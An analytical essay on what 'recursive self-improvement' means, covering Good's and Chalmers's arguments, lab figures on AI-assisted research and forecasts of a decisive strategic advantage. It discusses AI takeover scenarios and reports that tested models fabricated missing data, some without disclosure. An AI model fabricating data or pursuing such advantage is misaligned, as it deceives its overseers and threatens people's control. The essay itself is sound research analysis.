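# Readings of recursive self-improvement and which of them matter for strategic advantage

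## What recursive self-improvement means and the terms needed to discuss it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI to improve AI, where the improved AI then makes further improvements. The idea dates back to the 1960s and was theoretical for most of its history. In 2025 and 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI systems began to use the phrase for their own work, and it came into general use without an agreed meaning.

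The sentence "AI will recursively improve itself" can mean at least three things. An engineer may mean that a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on request, writes much of the code for its own next version. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong mentioned this view in a discussion titled *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, with Anthropic's agent Claude Code as the example. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a larger change, a future in which each version of the company's model, Claude, builds the next with no human involved. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion described a third possibility, a program that rewrites its own structure and keeps its memories and goals intact.

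The engineer's version is ordinary practice in 2026. Clark's version had not happened when he described it, and the LessWrong post's author would not be surprised if the third version were impossible for neural networks. So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the sentence is true, because they have different versions in mind.

### The history of the phrase

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea, though not under its current name, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and he called the expected result an "intelligence explosion". The origin of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is less clear. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit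 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it in texts of 2001 and 2008, and think it plausible that he coined it.

Yudkowsky used the phrase to describe a "seed AI", a machine designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of 28 publications, quotes this description from an essay that appeared in print in 2007. Yudkowsky dated the writing to 2002 in a mailing-list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006). He expected true recursive self-improvement to appear late, once the program already had general intelligence and a good grasp of its own workings. The phrase is now often used very differently, to describe coding assistants.

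By December 2008 the phrase also carried a prediction about speed. According to the summary in a later LessWrong rerun of Yudkowsky's post on recursive self-improvement, he held that a process good at developing other processes should either stall or shoot upward once turned on itself, and that progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more guarded in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage that Cunningham quotes, an early AI designs an improved version of itself, and the process "might continue long enough to result in an intelligence explosion". Bostrom thus uses the phrase for the process, with an explosion as one possible result.

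The laboratories have used the term less consistently. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered an Anthropic research agenda that reported signs of AI helping to speed up AI research and development, and called this recursive self-improvement. Four weeks later, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Clark reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, adding that "we are not there yet".

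Their piece made the phrase famous. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI announced it saw early signs of RSI in today's systems and that the Japanese research organisation Sakana AI launched an RSI Lab. The same article judged RSI to be distant. It and OpenAI were probably using the term differently, since the article meant agents that manage the whole process in an endless loop, and OpenAI can hardly have meant that by early signs. In his newsletter, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which a system is smart enough to design its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up at a compounding rate. By September OpenAI was publishing an account of its research that used the abbreviation without expanding it, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed. Willison defines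 RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", which includes the successor from Clark's maximalist version but, like the prosaic version, doesn't require AI to do the work alone.

### What different authors count

Most of the terms in Cunningham's survey appear only once, because each author coins a word for their own threshold. The thresholds also differ in kind. Some definitions specify an ability. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, for example, describe AI that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Others specify an economic outcome. William Nordhaus places the "Singularity" at economic growth above 20% a year, while Philippe Aghion and his co-authors use "singularities" for machine intelligence or economic growth that becomes unbounded in finite time. Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe the process of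 improvement. An AI company could automate its researchers without speeding up progress much, and AI progress could speed up for years before economic growth approached 20%.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill narrowed the dispute in a note for METR, the research organisation where both work. They write that everyone takes RSI to involve feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback as RSI. Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Favaro and Clark require full autonomy. The note lists LessWrong with the people who count any feedback, but the LessWrong wiki entry on RSI is stricter. It requires a system to improve its own ability to make improvements, and it excludes human progress because people have accumulated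 knowledge for fifty thousand years with the same brains.

Full autonomy and super-exponential growth do not imply each other. If improvements become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them, a laboratory with no human researchers left will still slow down. Growth could also become super-exponential while people still do part of the work. In the mathematical model of the research process in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback becomes self-amplifying when its strength exceeds the rate at which further progress gets harder. This can happen at any level of capability, and before anyone sees an acceleration. Rapid progress can also happen without self-amplification, so a fast year at a laboratory is weak evidence for either Lambert's reading or Clark's.

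Cunningham and colleagues responded to the confusion by dropping RSI as a technical term. They ask whether AI shows *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their test measures how much faster new improvements arrive when *algorithmic efficiency*, the capability a system gets from a given amount of calculation, rises by 1% and outside inputs stay fixed. If improvements arrive more than 1% faster, growth accelerates. If they arrive exactly 1% faster, growth continues at a steady exponential rate, and if less than 1% faster, it tails off. The condition for acceleration could later stop holding if a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments weakens the feedback.

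The same economists reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. Many others use it for any rapid increase in capability caused by AI improving AI. Only the looser sense could describe an actual event, since no real machine reaches infinite capability.

### Trivial, tautological, and false or unproven claims

In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, Alexey Turchin complains that writers often use "self-improving" AI as "magic words" that explain everything. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a way to break the spell in a short LessWrong post whose title gives its thesis, *Reasonable interpretations of Recursive Self Improvement are either trivial, tautological or false?*

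His trivial interpretation is that AI systems will improve by using more hardware. The tautological one is that a generally intelligent machine will think about its own thinking, as people do, because this metacognition is plausibly part of what general intelligence is. The interpretation he calls false depends on large undiscovered gains in how machines learn. He finds it plausible that in many domains present learning methods are already close to the best that a given amount of computation allows. One person who replied gave that view a probability of about 20%, which is a good reason to widen the label "false" to "false or unproven".

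The three labels are more useful than the examples that came with them. A trivial claim is true but predicts little. For example, the claim that AI tools help people who build AI can be trivial in this sense even if the tools greatly change how those people work. A tautological claim is true by definition. If "ultraintelligent" already means better than people at designing machines, no observation could show that an ultraintelligent machine is worse at it. For the same reason, we can't use the claim to predict when or how fast anything will happen. False or unproven claims are substantial, but the evidence contradicts them or fails to establish them. An example is the claim that self-improvement must run away once it starts.

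Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition as much as on the facts. The claim is trivially true if any feedback counts, but by Anthropic's own account it was false in June 2026 if the term requires full autonomy. Speakers go wrong when they show that the trivial claim is true and then draw conclusions that only the unproven claim of full autonomy would support.

### One round of improvement

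One small example is a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. Staff give Claude code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that these figures depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they should not be read as speed-ups of real training runs.

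A *model* is a trained network, essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the network produces useful output. The test involves two models, Claude and the small model that the code trains. A model's *architecture* is its structure, such as the transformer used in current frontier models. Two models can share an architecture but differ in size and training data. *Compute* is the amount of calculation available for training a model, running it or experimenting with it. The *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way of dividing up tasks. In the test, it lets Claude execute the code and read the clock. Engineers can improve a scaffold without changing the model's weights, so a claim that an AI "got better" may refer to a new model or only to new software around an old one. *Capability* is what the resulting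 system can do, measured on a chosen scale, which in this test is the speed-up.

Better methods can substitute for more compute. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation of what it calls a compute multiplier. If a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold multiplier allows Anthropic to train it with 25. Alternatively, the company can use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have required 400. In both cases, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled without any new chips.

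A *round* of recursive self-improvement is one full pass through the improvement loop, from one AI system to a better one; other authors call it an iteration or a generation. The better system may be an altered version of the old one (self-modification) or a separate system (successor building). Claude does not complete a round in the speed test, however many attempts it makes, because the code gets faster while Claude stays the same. To complete one, Claude would have to find a faster way of training models like itself, Anthropic would have to use it to train a stronger Claude, and the stronger Claude would have to take over the search.

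*Generation time* is how long one round takes, which in this example would include the search, the training run and any testing in between. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that modellers have neglected this quantity although it plays a pivotal role. According to his mathematics, growth cannot head for infinity in finite time unless generation time rapidly approaches zero. Generation time also matters for less dramatic forecasts, since ten rounds take five years at six months each but only ten weeks at a week each. A forecast therefore needs the generation time as well as the number of rounds to give a date, and it needs the gain per round to show how capable the final system will be.

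### Why the reading affects forecasts of strategic advantage

A *decisive strategic advantage* is an advantage large enough for one actor or system to achieve complete world domination. Forecasts of such an advantage often rest on recursive self-improvement, and the chosen reading of that term can largely determine the forecast before any evidence comes in. Clark told Axios in May 2026 that he saw a chance of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. If all feedback counts as recursive self-improvement, the chance of it by that date is 100%, because it has already happened. That certainty is almost no help in predicting domination, since Anthropic and OpenAI both use coding agents on their own software and neither has achieved it.

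Full autonomy would be more informative, since the number of human researchers would no longer limit a company's progress. Anthropic expects the pace would then depend on compute supply or on how quickly AI systems discover efficiencies. A company with autonomous AI researchers but little compute might gain less than its rivals fear.

Self-sustaining acceleration bears most directly on the gap between a leader and a follower. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart. As long as algorithmic efficiency doubles every six months, the leader stays twice as efficient as the follower, however long the race lasts. If the doubling time for both falls to three months and stays there, the same six-month lead eventually makes the leader four times as efficient. With a doubling time of one month, it makes the leader 64 times as efficient.

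A factor of 64 may or may not be enough to dominate anyone. In the discussion of Gietelink Oldenziel's post, one commenter asked only whether any form of self-improvement, recursive or not, would lead to a strategic advantage. To the commenter, it did not matter whether a system improved itself "12 times or 2 times". On this view, the thing to estimate is the level of capability at which others can no longer resist, which a system might reach in one large step or many small ones.

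## The trivial reading: AI helps to improve AI

On the weakest reading of recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then helps make the next one. The help can be of any size and doesn't have to grow from one system to the next. People may still do nearly all of the work, and they might have managed without the AI.

The claim that AI helps to improve AI is so weak that it could hardly be false. It is true today, and AI laboratories have published figures that support it. But many older technologies also helped to improve themselves without leading to runaway progress.

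### Technologies that help to improve themselves

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the weak definition fits "almost any technology since the dawn of humanity". Compilers, which translate human-readable code into instructions that a processor can run, are an unusually literal case. Developers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates. When they write a new version that produces faster programs, they first translate it with the old compiler. They then use the result to translate the same source code again, which makes the compiler itself faster. Repeating this step produces an identical program. Further gains require a programmer to devise another optimisation, which a compiler cannot do.

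Chip design has a longer-lasting loop. Engineers design new processors with software that runs on older ones, and each faster generation lets them test more designs in the same time. But according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Better chips help chip designers, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

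*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, gives AlphaEvolve as the clearest existing example of AI helping to improve AI. AlphaEvolve is a Google coding agent that searches for better programs by generating many candidates and scoring each one automatically. Among other things, it found faster routines for multiplying matrices (a basic operation in neural networks), better data-centre scheduling and simpler circuits for AI chips. Google used these in its own AI infrastructure. That is enough to make the weak reading true, but it doesn't show how much sooner Google's next model arrived.

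### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, by the company's count. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The count covers only production code, and Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more for all code, including scripts and experiments. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines come from automatic generators, not people.

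Claude's share of the lines of code doesn't measure its share of the research, because engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, since it measures quantity over quality. When Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

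In September, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as programming. Its main result, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

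"Leads" means less here than in ordinary speech, since a person still writes the prompt and oversees the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Any such percentage also depends on how the company divides research into tasks and how it weights them.

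OpenAI made a similar announcement eleven days earlier. *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio doesn't measure useful work. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the available compute had also grown significantly, so the increase isn't due to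 agents alone. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these numbers.

All of these figures come from companies that sell the systems. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick detected "some marketing" in Anthropic's report on Claude's share of its code, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics. The weak reading, though, would still be true if every one of the figures were several times too high.

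### How faster coding affects the pace of research

Suppose that researchers spend 40% of their time on coding and that AI makes coding five times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 60 hours for everything else and 8 hours for the coding. Research therefore runs

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1 / (0.6 + 0.08) ≈ 1.47

times as fast as before. A fivefold gain in one activity has turned into an overall gain of 47%.

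Speeding up coding further would add little. If AI made it another five times faster, the 8 hours would shrink to 1.6, and research would run 1.62 times as fast as at the start. If coding took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, and research would run 1.67 times as fast. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic has already met one such limit, when Claude began producing much more code and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

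The formula assumes that people do the same mix of work as before, but they may take on projects that weren't worthwhile when coding was slower, in which case 1.47 is too low. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the job, and Anthropic says the work would otherwise not have been done. The number is too high if researchers spend part of the time they save checking code they did not write, or if their experiments have to wait for compute.

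Even if the factor of 1.47 were exactly right, it would mean only that the laboratory works at a faster but steady pace and reaches each milestone sooner. For AI to keep speeding up its own progress, the better AI that the laboratory builds would have to raise the factor again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements.

### Evidence against a present acceleration

AI capabilities have been growing faster on at least one prominent measure. Anthropic cites METR's data showing that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. We can't infer from the shorter doubling time how much of the progress came from AI's help with research, how much from people and how much from hardware, because the other inputs were growing rapidly too. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates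 that staff numbers at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

The economists therefore made a rough estimate of AI's own effect, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculated that each one-unit rise in the index would have to make AI research and development at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs. They put the actual effect at around 9% since the launch of coding agents. On this estimate, the feedback is real but too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own.

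The paper emphasizes that both the data and the model behind these percentages are very uncertain. The 9% is based on engineers' self-reported productivity gains, which were 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about 4 times at Anthropic. If engineers overestimate their gains, the true effect is probably further below the threshold. I think the comparison is more useful as a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining loop has started than as a measure of how far away one is.

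Research judgement is another weak point. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. But on another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Such a model is useful as a second opinion, but it would be a poor replacement for a researcher who usually chooses well.

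Tests outside the laboratories have also found that AI-produced research can look better than it is. In ResearchArena, described by Mingguang Chen and colleagues, frontier coding agents carried out whole research projects. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers matched the average score of human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews by people, and reviews that also considered the material behind the papers, showed that this result was overstated. In a separate test, all seven leading models tested made up data when the data they needed were missing, although some disclosed it. A laboratory that relies on such agents has to spend time checking their work, which reduces the speed-up.

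### Bounded self-refinement and open-ended improvement

The same survey classifies research on self-improvement by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. It divides the technical papers into four groups:

| What the system improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | An agent revises its answers or rewrites its own scaffold | 393 |
| Its weights, through a training phase | A model trains on data that it generated | 340 |
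| The evaluator that defines "better" | Researchers train a model to judge answers more reliably | 318 |
| The research process | An agent proposes hypotheses and runs experiments | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

How closed the loop is depends on who checks the changes. In the most open loop, a person reviews every change. In a partly closed loop, an automatic signal such as a test result guides the changes, while people audit the outcome and control deployment. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

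Mingguang Chen and colleagues use these two questions to separate *bounded self-refinement* from *open-ended* recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external standard. Anthropic's test of how fast Claude can make training code run is bounded because Claude can't change the correctness checks or the clock. In open-ended improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the process of improvement, and no fixed external standard constrains it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers are about bounded self-refinement, mostly in the middle arrangement, with people auditing the results.

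An AI system can run an improvement loop without human involvement and still work within limits that people set. The survey's most striking example is A-Evolve-Training, a system that managed the post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training) of a 30-billion-parameter model. For several weeks, with no person in the loop, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, it detected that its internal test scores were rising but its external results were not, and it stopped treating high internal scores as a good sign. However, people had chosen the objective and the range of changes it could try.

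The survey is a limited guide to the state of the art. It sorts papers largely by keywords in their titles and abstracts, with corrections by one person. It also notes that outsiders can see work inside frontier laboratories only when the laboratories publish it, so the most advanced loops may be missing.

A system can get better every round without getting better at making improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined this problem in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, using 114 studies they collected in October 2026, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. They call the procedure that proposes changes the *improver*. To test whether a later improver is better than an earlier one, researchers can run a swap test, in which they give both improvers the same starting system and budget and compare the resulting systems. Without the common starting point,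 a later improver may look better only because it began with a better system.

Zihan Chen and colleagues found that 23 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with a matched budget. Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop, so in most of the others a good result could have been luck. The improvers may have improved, but most studies did not run the experiment needed to find out.

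The laboratories' figures have the same limitation. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose sharply between February and August, but the share alone doesn't show whether Claude improved, staff learned to delegate more, or both. A swap test would give an older and a newer Claude the same research problems, compute and human help, and then compare the models they produced.

### Whether a weak loop can become a strong one

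Once everyone agrees that AI helps to improve AI, the useful questions are how much it speeds up research and whether that speedup is growing. Someone who thinks AI makes research 5% faster and someone who thinks it makes research five times faster both accept the weak reading, but they should expect very different things from the next few years.

A defender of the weak reading can reply that strong loops start out as weak ones, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose AI becomes able to run and analyse experiments as well as write code, so that it makes 70% of the work five times faster instead of 40%. Research then runs 2.27 times as fast as it would without AI. At 90% of the work, the factor is 3.57. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction takes a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and everything else took no time, research could run up to 20 times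 as fast while people still made every major decision. The gain in the original example was small because AI left 60% of the work untouched, and that share may soon shrink.

There are signs of movement in that direction. Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect of better AI on research productivity has been increasing recently, and their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill list several bottlenecks that could stall an acceleration, such as shortages of data or compute, but do not consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

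AI may take over the easy parts of research first and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in work where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than in work where checking is hard, such as finding a better architecture. If so, AI's share of the work could rise rapidly, and then the remaining work could change very little for a long time. Compilers have satisfied the weak reading for decades without going beyond it.

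Better data could help show whether the loop is getting stronger or only more active. The economists ask AI laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. If efficiency grew faster with each new model while spending on people and compute stayed level, the weak loop would be turning into a strong one.

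## The tautological reading: conclusions built into the definitions

Better data from AI companies would not help anyone judge a claim that is true by definition. Only part of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is true by definition, since it starts with a definition and ends with a forecast. The early steps are certain, and readers can easily assume that the later ones are too, although those need evidence.

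### Good's argument step by step

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of the argument takes him one sentence, which contains several steps:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | The definition |
| Designing machines is an intellectual activity | The ordinary meaning of the words |
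| So the machine far surpasses every person at designing machines | Logic alone |
| So it could design even better machines | Logic, if better machines are possible and within its reach |
| There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind | Evidence that the gains continue and stay large enough |

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplies the reasoning behind "even better machines". A machine that is better than people at design can design something better than the best machine people can design. If people designed that machine, it can therefore design something better than itself.

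This works only if a better machine is possible. If the machine were already as good as a machine can be, it could be a better designer than people only by producing the same designs faster or more cheaply. Good's definition also compares the machine with any one person, but hundreds of people may have designed it. A machine could far surpass each of them and still not surpass all of them working together.

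Good knew he was assuming there was room for improvement. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" and called it "odds on" that it did not. In one note he suggested a possible cause of a ceiling, which was that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as some companies and countries are too large to run well. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer, for example that a larger head would make them top-heavy. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on biology and engineering, not on the definition.

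The argument also leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine. Good guessed 1978 in the earlier essay. In a later passage, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, but the argument only describes what would happen if one existed, so the missed dates don't refute it.

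The largest gap in the argument is between one better machine and an explosion. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine A, and A designs machine B. The definition compares machines only with people, so B could be better than A at mathematics, or cheaper to run, and still be no better at designing machines. The series may then stop at B. We could call B "better" only if it is also a better designer than A, but that standard is harder to meet, so we could no longer be sure that A can produce a better machine. Being a better designer than one's makers therefore supports at most one further step. It also doesn't determine the size of that step, and a series of ever-smaller steps can continue forever without getting far.

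Good answered a different objection, that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger or acquiring new equipment. This replaces building a successor with self-modification, but it adds no information about how large each improvement would be.

### Chalmers's version and the proportionality thesis

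Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

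The step from AI to AI+ depends on an "extendible" method, which Chalmers defines as one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. By that definition, an extendible method leads to AI+ almost automatically, but the first AI may not come from such a method. Chalmers thinks machine learning probably qualifies, because people could improve the learning algorithm. Copying a human brain in software may not qualify, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent.

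For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in their intelligence δ. From AI₁ on, each system creates the next, which exceeds it by at least δ. He treats it as true by definition that if there is any AI+, there is a first one, and that absent defeaters, a system will use its capacities. The substantive claim is that a system at least δ more intelligent than its creator can create a system at least δ more intelligent than any its creator could create.

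That claim is an instance of what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fills a gap in Good's definition by guaranteeing that the next step is possible and that it won't be too small. Prinz (2012) summarizes the argument more loosely, as a simple induction in which intelligence of degree n leads us to expect intelligence of degree n+1, whatever n is. This leaves out how far apart the degrees are, and unless we know that, even an endless series of increases may not reach superintelligence.

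The thesis also depends on how we measure intelligence. Suppose three successive systems score 100, 200 and 400 on a test, each score twice the one before. On a logarithmic version of the same scale, they score 2, 2.3 and 2.6, and the gains are only about 15% and 13%. The same systems therefore satisfy proportionality on one scale but not the other. Chalmers responds by restricting the argument to measures that match our intuitive idea of intelligence. That rules out the most artificial scales, but we can't judge by intuition whether one system is 10% or 50% more intelligent than another.

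In another version, he avoids the word "intelligence". He considers any capacity G, such as programming ability, and calls it "self-amplifying" if we can create a system with more G than we have and if, from then on, increasing a system's G always increases the most G it can create at least proportionately. Suppose the best system we can build has δ times our G, where δ is now a ratio greater than 1. That system can build one with at least δ² times our G, and the nth generation can have at least δⁿ times our G. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase and each generation gains 10%, 49 generations are enough.

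The mathematics is correct, but Chalmers himself says that the explosion in G follows from the premise that G is self-amplifying, so the definition of "self-amplifying" effectively includes the explosion. To learn anything about the world, we need to know whether any real capacity fits that definition, at least over the number of generations required.

Even then, an explosion in programming ability would not automatically extend to other abilities. Chalmers's list of capacities that people care about includes creating weapons and taking over the world, and he notes that many capacities on the list are probably not self-amplifying. Those would explode only if they were sufficiently correlated with a self-amplifying capacity. A forecast of strategic advantage therefore depends on that correlation as much as on the explosion.

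Chalmers offers some evidence for proportionality. He thinks a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10% in the next generation. He also suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The Turing example shows that a small advantage in ability can have large effects, but it doesn't show that the advantage would grow from one generation to the next, because Turing's computer was not a better designer of computers than Turing.

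Chalmers acknowledges that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, although he thinks one is more likely to fail because people or machines choose not to bring it about. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he responded to 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) does attack the growth assumptions, calling them scientifically implausible and arguing that Chalmers's defence fails.

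### How "exponential" enters the argument

Many people assert a growth rate without stating the proportionality thesis. The LessWrong wiki entry says that a system can improve itself in a linear succession of steps, but if it improves its ability to improve itself, "each step will yield exponentially more improvements". Exponential growth doesn't follow from this description, because getting better at improving means at most that each gain is larger than the last, and gains can grow without growing exponentially.

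Each gain can be larger than the one before without growth being exponential. If the gains are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, they add up to 55 after ten rounds and 210 after twenty. If they are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, always moving halfway to 2, the totals are about 18 and 38, and growth soon becomes almost linear. If they are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the totals are 1,023 and 1,048,575. Of these three series, only the last grows exponentially. Calling the growth exponential assumes that gains grow in proportion to the level already reached, which is the proportionality thesis again. It is also an assumption that gains grow at all, since the remaining improvements may be harder to find.

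Exponential growth can also be fast or slow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms, is above 1. In the Chicago reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because the growth depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged after a delay. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is also exponential growth but 1,200 times faster. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to introduce what he considers the open question: how much further improvement an AI gets by reinvesting its gains. He doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium.

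Other writers put the answer into the definition. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a "truly" recursively self-improving system as one that, in theory, does not suffer diminishing returns and whose improvements become more substantial with time. A system whose gains shrink doesn't meet this definition, so Yampolskiy counts the self-optimising compiler as ordinary self-improvement. Reserving a term for a special case is reasonable, and he says it is still an open problem whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one. But calling a real system recursively self-improving doesn't show that it will escape diminishing returns.

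### A test for definitional claims

A simple test for a tautology is to ask what observation would show the claim to be false. No observation would disprove the claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, or the claim that a recursively self-improving system in Yampolskiy's sense will keep making larger improvements.

Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 1978 was a real prediction, and it turned out to be false. Proportionality also becomes a real prediction once someone fixes a scale. For example, someone might claim that any AI that scores 10% higher than its predecessor on a given benchmark will design a successor that scores at least another 10% higher. One properly run trial in which the best successor scores only 5% higher would refute the claim.

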